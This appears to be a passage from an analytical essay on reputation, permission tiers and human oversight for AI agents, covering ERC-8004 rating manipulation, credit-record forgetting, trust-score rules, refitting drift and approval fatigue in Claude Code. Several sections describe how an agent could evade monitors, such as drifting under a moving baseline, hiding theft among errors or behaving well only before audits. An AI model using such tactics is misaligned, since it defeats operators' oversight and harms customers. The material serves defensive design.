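Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, where anyone can create an identity without permission. Its identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent's services. Its reputation registry stores client feedback, and a planned third registry would hold independent checks of agents' work.

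For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the identity and feedback records made on three blockchains between the launch in early 2026 and 13 May. The third registry wasn't yet running on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
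| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags are inferences from patterns of activity, so some may be wrong. Even so, a small group can dominate the ratings. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, and the roughly 45 flagged accounts affected the displayed reputations of 81.4% of its rated agents.

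The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a fresh address. It also accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The standard warns against using unfiltered averages and expects others to build systems that select trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer did not yet exist.

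When ratings are this cheap and buyers believe them, the reset cost is close to zero, which is the worst case in *Tempting the Agent*. If buyers don't believe them, reputation attracts no business and gives agents no reason to behave well.

The registry also keeps feedback attached to a token by default, even if the owner points the token to a different file or sells it. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rated agent may not perform the same way for its buyer. A transfer isn't necessarily a sale, though. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 on to separate addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. One argument for allowing sales comes from a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, cited by Friedman and Resnick, in which the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to stay honest until the end.

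*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global score puts no limit on what a buyer can lose by relying on it. Its alternative limits payments according to how much trust honest participants have extended to a group of agents. Adding fake identities to the group doesn't raise that limit. This would also help with copies, because a thousand of them would share one limit.

### Tying agents to people

The most direct defense against re-entry is to attach each agent's record to someone who can't easily change identity. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an ownership chain that links every agent to a responsible person, who bears the sanctions for its conduct. Violations would then remain on the owner's record through model updates, new names and copies, while evidence of competence could stay with the version that produced it.

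This can reduce privacy. Sato notes that a personal assistant's record may count as personal data under European and Japanese law, and that combining sessions can reveal when an agent works and what it does. Someone may reasonably want an agent to ask about an illness without linking those questions to their purchases. Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, describes the underlying conflict as wanting repercussions for undesirable speech but not for desirable speech. Technical protections only partly resolve this conflict. Chishti and colleagues warn that adding noise to protect private data weakens verification, while proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being checked require extra computing.

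Identity requirements can also exclude honest people who lack the right documents, and they don't stop every fraud. The New Jersey credit-card group, for example, invented borrowers.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a compromise in which an intermediary gives each person one permanent pseudonym per "arena", such as a marketplace or a set of support groups. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym inside, which the intermediary never sees. Other participants can then verify that the pseudonym is its owner's only one in that arena, but nobody can tell whose it is. A wider arena makes misconduct harder to escape, but also makes it easier to connect activities that someone wants to keep apart.

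For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner and cover all of the owner's agents, or a banned developer could register another agent. That seems enough for small transactions, where losing the pseudonym costs the owner more than a single theft brings in, but not when one abuse could be worth more than all of the owner's future business in that arena. For permissions that would allow such an abuse, it is reasonable to require a legally accountable owner, even though some honest newcomers will then have to work through a company that can vouch for them. A business that deploys a supplier's agents under contract already has such an owner, so it can keep violations on the supplier's record with little further loss of privacy.

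## Lock-in and forgetting

Keeping violations on an owner's record makes them harder to escape, but it can also hold back a developer who fixed the fault long ago. Deleting them gives a fresh start to both that developer and anyone who cheated. Operators therefore have to decide how long old evidence should count.

A bad answer can lead to lock-in, where an agent's permissions no longer depend on its current behavior. The agent may be *shut out*, so that no amount of good work earns it wider permissions, or *entrenched*, so that it keeps its permissions however badly it works because others depend on it or nobody reviews it.

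### When a stable permission is deserved

An agent may stay on the same tier for two years because its work has been equally good throughout. It is locked in only if its permissions would stay the same even if its conduct changed.

An operator can test part of this on a copy of the record. If the agent is trusted, the operator can add 20 invented failures and run the scoring software again. With a lifetime Beta score and 1,000 recorded successes, the test will show that the score barely falls. Such an agent could fail 110 times in a row and still score 0.9. If the agent is on a low tier, the operator can add invented successes and see how many it takes to promote it.

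The test covers only the formula. An agent that has been shut out may need only 50 good payments to qualify but not be allowed to make any, and refused actions leave no outcomes to learn from. Sato also points out that people may never carry out a review. An agent can then keep its authority while its work gets worse, and another that deserves more can wait indefinitely. Sato criticizes fixed credentials for this, but a score doesn't solve the problem if nobody reads the software's recommendations.

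Dependence on an agent can also make demoting it too expensive. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, and the staff who used to handle them have moved to other jobs. If a demotion required someone to approve every refund, at two minutes each, the operator would need more than four full-time reviewers the next morning. The operator will be tempted to make an exception, and the developer may know this. The operator could test for this problem in advance by moving the agent down a tier for an hour on a quiet day and checking whether the work still gets done. If it doesn't, the operator needs a second agent or trained staff before its threat of demotion is credible.

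### People without a credit score

In consumer credit, some people lack a usable track record. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 2.7% of US adults, or about 7.0 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record that the study's scoring model couldn't score. For 3.9% of adults the record held too little information, and for 5.9% it was "stale", with no recently reported activity.

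The CFPB's older, widely cited estimate was that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 5.8%, because the original data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

More than twice as many people had a stale record as had no record. This should concern operators who want to give failed agents a fresh start by ignoring old evidence, because the same rule also discards old successes. An agent that did excellent seasonal work last year could be treated as if it had no record when it returns.

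These figures don't show how many people lenders wrongly refuse, since some people without a score may not want credit and others may be poor risks. The share of adults with a score rose from 81.6% to 87.5% between 2010 and 2020, although these percentages can't show how long any one person went without a score.

### When a bankruptcy disappears

US law requires credit bureaus to stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years. The date doesn't depend on the borrower's recent behavior, so the deletion is a natural test of forgetting. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) uses the credit reports of about 44,000 people who had filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts, and 20,000 people whose reports showed no such filing. To isolate the effect of deletion, it compares changes in the filers' reports during the tenth year after bankruptcy with changes during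 other years.

The people who gained most already had fairly good scores. Those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved up 19 percentile points on average. People in the lowest tenth barely moved, presumably because their reports contained plenty of other bad news. Lenders responded quickly, and in the group with the best scores, total credit card limits rose about $1,800 more than the usual trend.

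Musto followed 2,888 people whose bankruptcies had disappeared and compared them with people who had none on their reports, adjusting for everyone's score in July 1994.

| Former bankrupts, relative to what their 1994 position predicted | April 1996 | September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 6 points higher | 8 points lower |
| Total debt | $4,956 higher | $8,208 higher |
| Payments at least 30 days late | No clear difference | More likely |

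In a smaller set of monthly data, the boost to scores disappeared within a year. Musto concludes that deletion led to too much credit and eventually to more missed payments. That is plausible, but the long-run comparison is weaker than the short-run one because it has no group of similar bankrupts whose records stayed visible. Some of the later trouble might have happened anyway.

### Earlier deletion in Sweden

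A change in Sweden lets researchers compare people who waited different lengths of time for missed payments to leave their credit files. Until October 2003, the country's leading credit bureau usually deleted records of missed payments at the end of the calendar year in which they became three years old. It then began deleting each record exactly three years after the missed payment, which cut the average time on file from three and a half years to three.

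Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that borrowers applied for loans at almost twice the previous rate after their last bad mark disappeared, and their total credit eventually grew by more than half. Their scores were still better two and a half years later, unlike those of the bankrupts Musto studied.

Forgetting also had drawbacks. Borrowers whose marks disappeared sooner defaulted more often than those who had waited longer, and lenders offered less credit to people with a given score. Yet total defaults didn't rise, and borrowers as a whole had more access to credit, so Bos and Nakamura can't rule out that the shorter period was better.

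The kind of failure recorded may explain much of the difference from Musto's results. Swedish records included parking tickets, overdrafts and legal disputes, and a claim of about $13 was enough for a bad mark. Someone who forgot a parking ticket is probably a better risk than someone whose debts a court cancelled.

An earlier version of *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* reported that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years after their default records were deleted. Whether that relapse rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. If 27 of every 100 forgiven agents relapsed and the other 73 did useful work, forgiveness would be worthwhile only if a relapse did less than 2.7 times as much harm as a reliable agent did good. That could well be true for agents that issue small refunds, but not for agents with access to a customer database.

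A bad mark can also affect decisions outside lending. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) used the Swedish change to estimate that one more year of negative information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by $1,000. Their evidence suggests that the most creditworthy of the past defaulters bore these losses. But in the United States, *Bad Credit, No Problem* found that deleting a bankruptcy raised scores and borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. The harm outside lending therefore seems to depend on who else uses the record. An operator can limit such harm by ignoring an agent's record on unrelated tasks, for example by disregarding failures at refunds when deciding whether it may summarize documents.

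Removing bad records from credit reports can hurt borrowers who never had one. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* studied the removal of public records from US credit reports. People whose records were removed got 6% higher card limits and took on 6% more card debt. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell these borrowers apart from those whose records had been removed. Deleting agents' violations could similarly make operators more suspicious of honest agents that resemble the offenders.

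Deleting records of past failures need not do much overall harm. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that deleting bankruptcy records substantially benefits people who went bankrupt and only modestly reduces total welfare.

### What three rules do with ten early failures

Suppose an agent fails at its first ten actions, its developer fixes the fault, and it never fails again. The rule that sets its permissions determines how soon it can earn a high tier.

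An agent that fails its first 10 actions needs 98 successes to reach a threshold of 0.9 under a lifelong Beta score, because successes plus one must be at least nine times (failures plus one), and 9 × 11 − 1 = 98. If the rule instead takes a simple average of the last 50 actions, the agent reaches 0.9 after 45 straight successes, and after 50 the failures no longer count.

The window helps an honest agent recover, but if the rule uses only the average, an agent can also commit five abuses in every 50 actions indefinitely. (With a Beta score computed on the same 50 actions, the limit would be four.) The lifelong Beta score is no stricter in the long run, because a threshold of 0.9 also allows one abuse in every ten actions.

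Salehi-Abari and White designed a rule called AER that hardens after each abuse. Trust runs from −1 to 1. While trust is positive, each good action closes a fraction *α* of the gap between the agent's trust and 1. An abuse widens that gap by dividing it by 1 + *β*, where *β* is a negative number. (The division applies as long as trust is at least as large as *β* without its minus sign.) For example, with *β* = −0.2, an abuse at a trust of 0.8 widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.25, so trust falls to 0.75. To get back to where it was, the agent needs

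ln(1 + *β*) / ln(1 − *α*)

good actions. With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = −0.2, that is about 2.1. If these weights stayed fixed, it would be 2.1 after every abuse.

AER changes both weights each time the agent commits an abuse:

new *α* = old *α* × (1 + old *β*)

new *β* = old *β* − 0.1 × (1 + old *β*)

Salehi-Abari and White used the 0.1 setting in their simulations. The first abuse changes *α* to 0.08 and *β* to −0.28, so recovery takes 3.9 good actions. Recovery takes 7.3 after the second abuse, 14.2 after the third, and about 29, 65 and 158 after the next three. Salehi-Abari and White prove that the number keeps rising, so a cheat can't repeat a cycle of fixed length forever.

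The table compares the rules, using a threshold of 0.9 for the two averages and 0.8 for AER, which has a different scale. Except for the recovery times in the last column, the AER figures are new calculations from AER's formulas.

| Rule | Good actions needed after ten early failures | Abuses in a row that an agent can get away with after 99 good actions | Good actions needed per later abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
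| Lifelong Beta score | 98 | 10 | 9 every time |
| Average of last 50 actions | 45 | 5 | 9 on average |
| AER | About 103,000 | 10 | 3.9, then 7.3, 14.2, 29, 65, 158 and so on |

AER effectively shuts out the repaired agent. It also shuts out an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish mistakes from abuse. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every 100 actions would stay above 0.8 until its 22nd mistake. By then *α* would be so small that the agent would need about 30 trillion good actions to get back above 0.8.

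AER does not stop every cheat either. The proof covers an agent that cheats as soon as its trust reaches the threshold. An agent that first completes 99 good actions is so close to full trust that it still has a trust of 0.91 after ten abuses in a row.

A rule could become stricter after each violation without making recovery impossible. For example, an operator might require 50 clean actions in a row after the first violation, 100 after the second and 200 after the third, then have a person decide what happens after any further violation. A careful agent that makes mistakes 1% of the time would need about 650 actions on average to complete a run of 200 clean ones, which is demanding but possible. A careless agent with a 5% error rate would need about 570,000, which practically excludes it. An agent that cheats deliberately could still pass if it can behave perfectly for 200 actions, so the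 operator would also have to limit how much it can gain from each abuse.

### Forgetting by time or by number of actions

AWS measures its window in actions, so the window doesn't move while an agent is idle. A trusted agent can return after six months with the same score, even if the systems it works with have changed. An agent that has failed can't clear its record if nobody gives it work.

A window of 50 actions may be too short for a busy agent. An agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day around the clock fills it in 72 minutes. If the first complaint about a bad refund arrives a week later, that refund will already have left the window. A window for refunds should therefore cover a minimum number of actions and at least as many days as complaints usually take to arrive.

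In Sato's design, scores instead move over time towards a baseline of 0.5, the score of a new agent. Without new evidence, the gap between a score and the baseline must shrink by at least half within 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. If the gap halves every 30 days, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.70 after 30 days and 0.60 after 60, and a score of 0.20 rises to 0.35 and then 0.425.

The draft's requirements for low scores contradict each other. One forbids a score from increasing without new evidence, while another has scores below the baseline improve towards it. Under the first requirement, an agent shut out at 0.20 gets no work, so its score stays there forever.

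If low scores recover over time, an agent that cheats can wait out its punishment. After 60 days, its score has risen three quarters of the way from 0.20 to a newcomer's score. But waiting can't earn it a high score, and it could already have returned under a new name. Recovery to the newcomer's score at least reduces the incentive to change names, and it lets the operator keep the old violations for investigators.

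Fading works less well against entrenchment. The draft states that a lower score doesn't by itself reduce the agent's authority and can only trigger a recommendation, which a person usually has to approve. Fading also starts over whenever new evidence arrives, so an agent may be able to keep a high score by doing an easy task now and then.

### A higher bar for promotion than for staying

A system has hysteresis when its state depends on which direction it came from, as with a heating thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21. In the AWS design, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter the Trusted tier but can stay there with 71. Two agents that both score 73 can therefore have different permissions if only one of them has previously reached 76.

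This is a mild case of both forms of lock-in. The agent below the boundary is kept out of the tier even though it performs as well as the agent just above, which is slightly protected from losing its place. An agent can also perform slightly worse after its promotion and keep the tier. If the score were a success rate over 50 actions, the agent could fail up to 12 times while earning the tier and up to 14 times once it was there.

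A five-point gap may also be too small to keep tiers stable. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, its success rate over 50 actions has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The AWS score combines five measures and may be steadier, but an operator should measure the noise before choosing the gap. A wider gap prevents more needless switching, but it also lets an agent keep its tier for longer after its work gets worse.

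### Separating errors from deliberate violations

An operator can forget different kinds of failure at different speeds. It could remove ordinary errors from the record after a few hundred actions or a few months, but keep deliberate violations until someone has found and fixed the cause. The repaired agent with ten early failures could then recover quickly, while an agent that had stolen once couldn't clear the theft with small, honest refunds. The Swedish results offer some support for treating forgotten bills differently from a refusal to pay.

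A single log entry rarely proves intent, particularly when the agent is a language model. An operator can look for more observable signs, such as an attempt to get around a restriction, a false report about what happened, or a benefit to someone connected with the developer. The operator can also treat an error as a violation if the developer knew about the fault and didn't fix it.

This helps agents that have been shut out, but it also gives dishonest agents a reason to make theft look like a mistake. If an honest agent sends 10 of its 1,000 daily refunds to the wrong person, a dishonest one could hide five more among them. At $40 each, that would bring in $73,000 a year. The pattern of errors might reveal the theft. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overpay and underpay, the chance of 20 in a row all being overpayments would be about one in a million. Real mistakes may lean one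 way for innocent reasons, so such a pattern would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove theft.

### Trials for agents without a record

None of these rules helps an agent that has no chance to act. An operator can give it that chance through a supervised trial, in which the agent does real work but a person checks each action before it takes effect. A company with 1,000 refunds a day could reserve 50 of them for trials. A new agent would then complete 60 refunds in a little over a day, and if none failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 5%. At three minutes per check, a reviewer would spend three hours on the trial.

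Trials can also let an agent regain permissions it lost because of an old failure, since the operator can test it on the kind of work that went wrong instead of waiting for thousands of unrelated successes.

An agent can behave well for 60 refunds and steal later, so a successful trial should lead to a tier with low limits on losses. An agent can also steal during the trial. If reviewers miss one bad refund in ten, each refund is worth $50, and the operator ends a trial at the first violation caught, an agent that attempts only bad refunds will get about $5.56 per identity on average. A developer with 1,000 identities would get over $5,500. Counting trials per owner instead of per agent removes most of that gain.

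### Expiry dates on high tiers

Trials don't help when an agent already has wide permissions and nobody reviews it. An operator can address this by making each agent's access to a high tier expire unless someone renews it based on recent evidence. An overlooked agent then ends up with fewer permissions. With 200 agents and a 90-day term, the operator would review two or three renewals each day.

If the developer knows the expiry date, it can make the agent behave well during the final week, so renewal should depend on audits drawn at random from the whole 90 days. An agent that doesn't expect renewal could still abuse its position on the last day. Limits on losses, rather than the expiry date, reduce how much it can take.

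Expiry can also penalize reliable agents, which may lose their tier just because no reviewer is available. In Sato's design, a session that ends because its credential expired counts slightly against the agent's Effectiveness score. It would be fairer to leave such sessions out of the score and move the agent down one tier instead of removing all its permissions.

An expiry date on an agent's permissions is least effective when others depend on the agent. The operator of the refund agent with no human backup will probably renew its tier regardless of the evidence. The operator would have to arrange a backup before it could let the tier expire, and it could require that refunds run successfully for an hour without the agent before each renewal.

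### Appeals

A shut-out agent may also have a bad record because of someone else's mistake, such as a reviewer misreading a refund rule. More good work is a poor remedy for a false entry, so the developer needs to be able to appeal it to someone who didn't make the original decision.

In Sweden, people can protest a claim before it becomes a bad mark on their credit record, and the credit bureau automatically sends them a copy of their file whenever a lender requests it. Operators could likewise notify a developer of each violation and share the log entry, leaving out customers' private data. These notices would also help dishonest developers learn what auditors can detect, so operators may want to withhold some details of how they found the violation.

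Developers can abuse appeals by filing many of them. If reviewers accept 5% of bad appeals, a developer that appeals the same violation 20 times has a 64% chance of winning at least once. Allowing only one appeal per violation, unless there is new evidence, would prevent this. Developers could also make false claims in an appeal, much as fraudsters report an invented borrower as a victim of identity theft, so the reviewer should check the evidence with someone other than the developer.

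Appeals can also work against entrenchment if customers and staff can use them to demand a review of a trusted agent. But competitors might file false complaints to get a rival demoted, so a complaint should only trigger an audit of the agent's recent work, and the audit's findings should determine whether the agent keeps its tier.

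## Drift in the permission rule and in human oversight

Audits and appeals give an operator new evidence, which it will sooner or later use to refit the permission rule. But agents and their developers were responding to the old rule, so the operator is fitting the new rule to behavior that the old one partly caused. After many refits, the rule can drift away from the standard people first intended. Human reviewers can drift too, by approving a little more each month.

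### Refitting a rule to behavior it caused

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows when repeated refitting converges. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification, the model of gaming described earlier, is a special case of performative prediction.

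Standard statistical learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the rule. If θ stands for the rule's settings, such as its weights and thresholds, then *D*(θ) is the distribution of records that appears while those settings are in use. Each refit chooses

next θ = the settings with the lowest average error on records from *D*(current θ)

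A rule is *stable* if refitting returns the same rule. The *best* rule is the one with the lowest error on the records it produces. A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one, as an example adapted from the paper shows.

Suppose an operator predicts how often each agent will succeed, then gives better tools to agents with high predictions and worse tools to those with low ones. Without this adjustment, strong agents would succeed 70% of the time and weak ones 30%. The adjustment raises or lowers an agent's success rate by a fifth of the gap between its predicted rate and 50%.

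| | Prediction for strong agents | Their actual success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rule | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best rule | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The best rule, meaning only the one with the lowest prediction error, makes exaggerated predictions. It predicts that weak agents will succeed 17% of the time, but they then succeed 23% of the time, compared with 25% under the stable rule. Its error is lower because more extreme predictions make outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. An operator presumably doesn't want to hold weak agents back just to make them more predictable.

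### When refitting settles and when it runs away

The simplest case has a single number. Suppose reliable refund agents write explanations of 40 words on average when no rule requires any. The operator makes 40 words the minimum for promotion. Developers respond with longer explanations, and each word the rule demands raises the average by *e* words. If the operator keeps resetting the minimum to the new average, then

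next = *m* + *e* × current

where *m* is 40. Perdomo and colleagues use this recursion with *m* = 1 in one of their proofs.

| Minimum length after | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 60 | 76 | 88 |
| Third | 70 | 108 | 146 |
| Fifth | 78 | 164 | 298 |
| Tenth | 80 | 261 | 1,038 |
| Eventually | 80 | 400 | No limit |

If *e* is between 0 and 1, the minimum settles at *m*/(1 − *e*). If *e* is 1, the minimum grows by 40 words at every refit, and above 1 it grows faster and faster. Even when the minimum settles, it has drifted, so that at *e* = 0.5 the operator ends up demanding twice as many words as it first intended, and the agents are no more careful than before.

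For rules with many settings, Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the records can shift when the settings change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a shift in the records moves the minimum. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the records or settings change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ equals β, so in the one-number case the condition is that *e* is below 1.

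Refitting can fail to converge if any of these assumptions is false. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also shows that these assumptions cannot guarantee faster convergence if each refit uses only the latest data.

A rule that is converging slowly can look as if it has already settled. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice people stop refitting once the updates are small enough. At *e* = 0.9, an update of 10 words still leaves the minimum 90 words short of where it would settle.

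Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated lender, using records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Everyone could adjust three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The adjustments didn't affect who defaulted. Refitting the lender's model converged in a few rounds when people could adjust only a little, but never settled when they could adjust a lot. A version that took small steps instead of refitting fully also converged when people adjusted little, even though none of its runs met the theoretical condition for convergence. An operator's permission rule may therefore settle even if it fails the condition, but this isn't guaranteed. The borrowers' responses came from a formula, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react.

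### Thresholds that never settle

Permission tiers don't meet the condition at all, because a tiny change in a score can completely change what an agent may do. Perdomo and colleagues' example of what can go wrong is easy to restate in terms of supervision.

An operator predicts how often an agent will fail. If the prediction is 50% or more, a person checks every action and the agent never fails. If it is lower, the agent works alone and always fails. After a period of failures, the operator updates the prediction to 100%, so supervision begins and the failures stop. The operator then updates the prediction to 0%, supervision ends, and the failures return. This cycle repeats forever because each time supervision prevents failures, the operator takes the result as evidence that the agent doesn't need supervision.

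Real thresholds can have sharp effects too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students just below a cutoff for predicted graduation receive extra help and their chance of graduating jumps.

They solve this by fitting each new rule to the whole history instead of the latest period, then picking at random among all the rules fitted so far. They prove that this mixture is stable however people respond, as long as the fitting method does almost as well over time as the best fixed rule in hindsight. In the supervision example, the prediction starts at 100%, then moves to 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, approaching 50%.

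But the agent still works alone, and fails, about half the time. The mixture is stable only in the sense that no other fixed prediction would have had a lower error. An operator who wants fewer failures would do better to keep supervising the agent. Choosing rules at random can also give identical agents different permissions, which would be hard to defend in an appeal.

Two later results make strong feedback more manageable. Trying a new rule on real agents is slow and risky, and in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo present a method that needs far fewer trials than their earlier one. Halving the permitted error multiplied the number of trials under the earlier method, but under the new one it adds a roughly fixed number for each setting in the rule.

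Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make refitting converge even when feedback is strong. In the one-number case the formula becomes

next = (*m* + *e* × current) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the strength of the penalty. At *e* = 1.2, the minimum length now settles at 133 words if δ is 0.5 and at 50 if δ is 1. The operator's choice of penalty therefore determines the level. Hardt's result is more useful for ranking agents than for setting a threshold, because the method recovers the pattern of the predictions but not their overall size.

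Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback before it does much harm. Without a penalty, three successive fits are enough:

*e* = (third − second) / (second − first)

For the minimums of 40, 88 and 145.6 words, this gives 57.6/48, or 1.2, so the operator can see that the rule will run away. The operator can then recover *m* as 88 − 1.2 × 40, which is the original 40 words. The calculation fails if something else changed between the fits, such as the underlying model or the mix of customers.

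### A baseline that moves with the agent

A rule can also drift without any refitting if it compares an agent with the agent's own recent past. Suppose a refund agent skips the order lookup on 5% of its refunds, and this share rises by 1.5 percentage points a week. A monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 5 points. For a steady rise of *d* points a week and a baseline of *k* weeks, the difference is always

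*d* × (*k* + 1) / 2

Here that is 3.75 points, so the monitor never raises an alarm. After 40 weeks the agent skips the lookup on 65% of refunds.

A longer baseline helps. If the monitor used the agent's whole history, and the agent had worked steadily for 20 weeks beforehand, the alarm would come in the fourth week of the rise. But this baseline also moves, so an agent that always stays just within the tolerance can shift by about another 3.5 points each time its record doubles in length.

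The AWS check for unusual tool use is of this kind because it compares each call with the agent's own history. AWS doesn't specify how far back the history goes. If the history covers only recent actions, an agent could gradually stop doing the lookup and still keep a high consistency score.

Several other checks in the AWS design stay fixed when the agent drifts. Of 20 planted test cases that require a lookup, the agent would fail about one at the start and 13 after 40 weeks. The safety floor is also fixed, but a skipped lookup might lower the accuracy score without changing the safety score. The delivery gate's tests are fixed too, but they run only when someone changes the agent, so they would miss drift caused by its memory or by a change in its customers. Operators' rejections cap the safety score, but this works only while the operators' own standard stays the same.

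### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the user approves each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

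Anthropic prefers the view that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that users become complacent after seeing many harmless actions, so they stop expecting trouble and turn off the permission requests.

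The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view less than it seems to. Suppose users of every experience level interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval. If 20% of turns run under automatic approval, the overall rate is 5%, and if 40% do, it is 9%. The whole increase could therefore come from more turns running under automatic approval, without users becoming more watchful under either setting.

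The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Few of these interruptions appear to be attempts to stop a dangerous action. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who distrust the agent may also give up before they reach 750 sessions, in which case the averages would rise even if no individual's behavior changed.

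A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the strategy reading some support. It covers about 400,000 sessions and rates how well each user understood the task. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Yet sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. So people who delegate more can also be better at steering. But users who understand a task may not have long experience with the agent, and they can finish it without noticing a harmful command along the way.

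To separate the two readings, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and plant known dangerous actions in their sessions. Users who were becoming complacent would stop fewer of those actions as they gained experience, while users who were supervising more selectively would stop about as many as before and spend less time on harmless actions. The researchers would also have to record whether users stopped each action before or after it took effect.

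### What approval rates hide

Newer figures suggest that complacency is the larger problem, at least for individual permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", and Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate at that time at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% by August 2026.

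A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The increase from 93% could mean that the agent improved, that users paid less attention or that Anthropic changed how it counted.

The August announcement describes a more informative, controlled test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

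The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own code might do better. Selection may also explain part of the fall within a session, since testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50. Even so, a reviewer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

People object when they have more to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though many probably did so over preferences rather than safety. An operator might get better supervision by asking people fewer, larger questions.

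Users also change the permission rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Each rule saves the user some clicking, but together the rules can remove most of the review that the default setting was meant to provide.

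Anthropic responded by making automatic review the default on several plans from 14 August. Software now checks each action and blocks risky ones. It caught 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its detection rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Willison, a software developer, accepts that this is better than constant permission requests but notes that it still misses 11%. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Manual review therefore returns in the sessions with the most blocked actions. Some of those will be long sessions, in which the testers performed worst.

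Tired reviewers can also inflate an agent's score. Suppose 30% of an agent's proposals deserve rejection. In the AWS design, a perfect reviewer would cap the agent's safety score at 70. A reviewer who caught 17% of the bad proposals would reject about 5% of all proposals, which would cap the score at 95. One who caught 5% of the bad proposals would cap it at 98.5. If the operator then refitted the rule to these approvals, the new rule would include the tired reviewers' leniency.

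### Remedies and their costs

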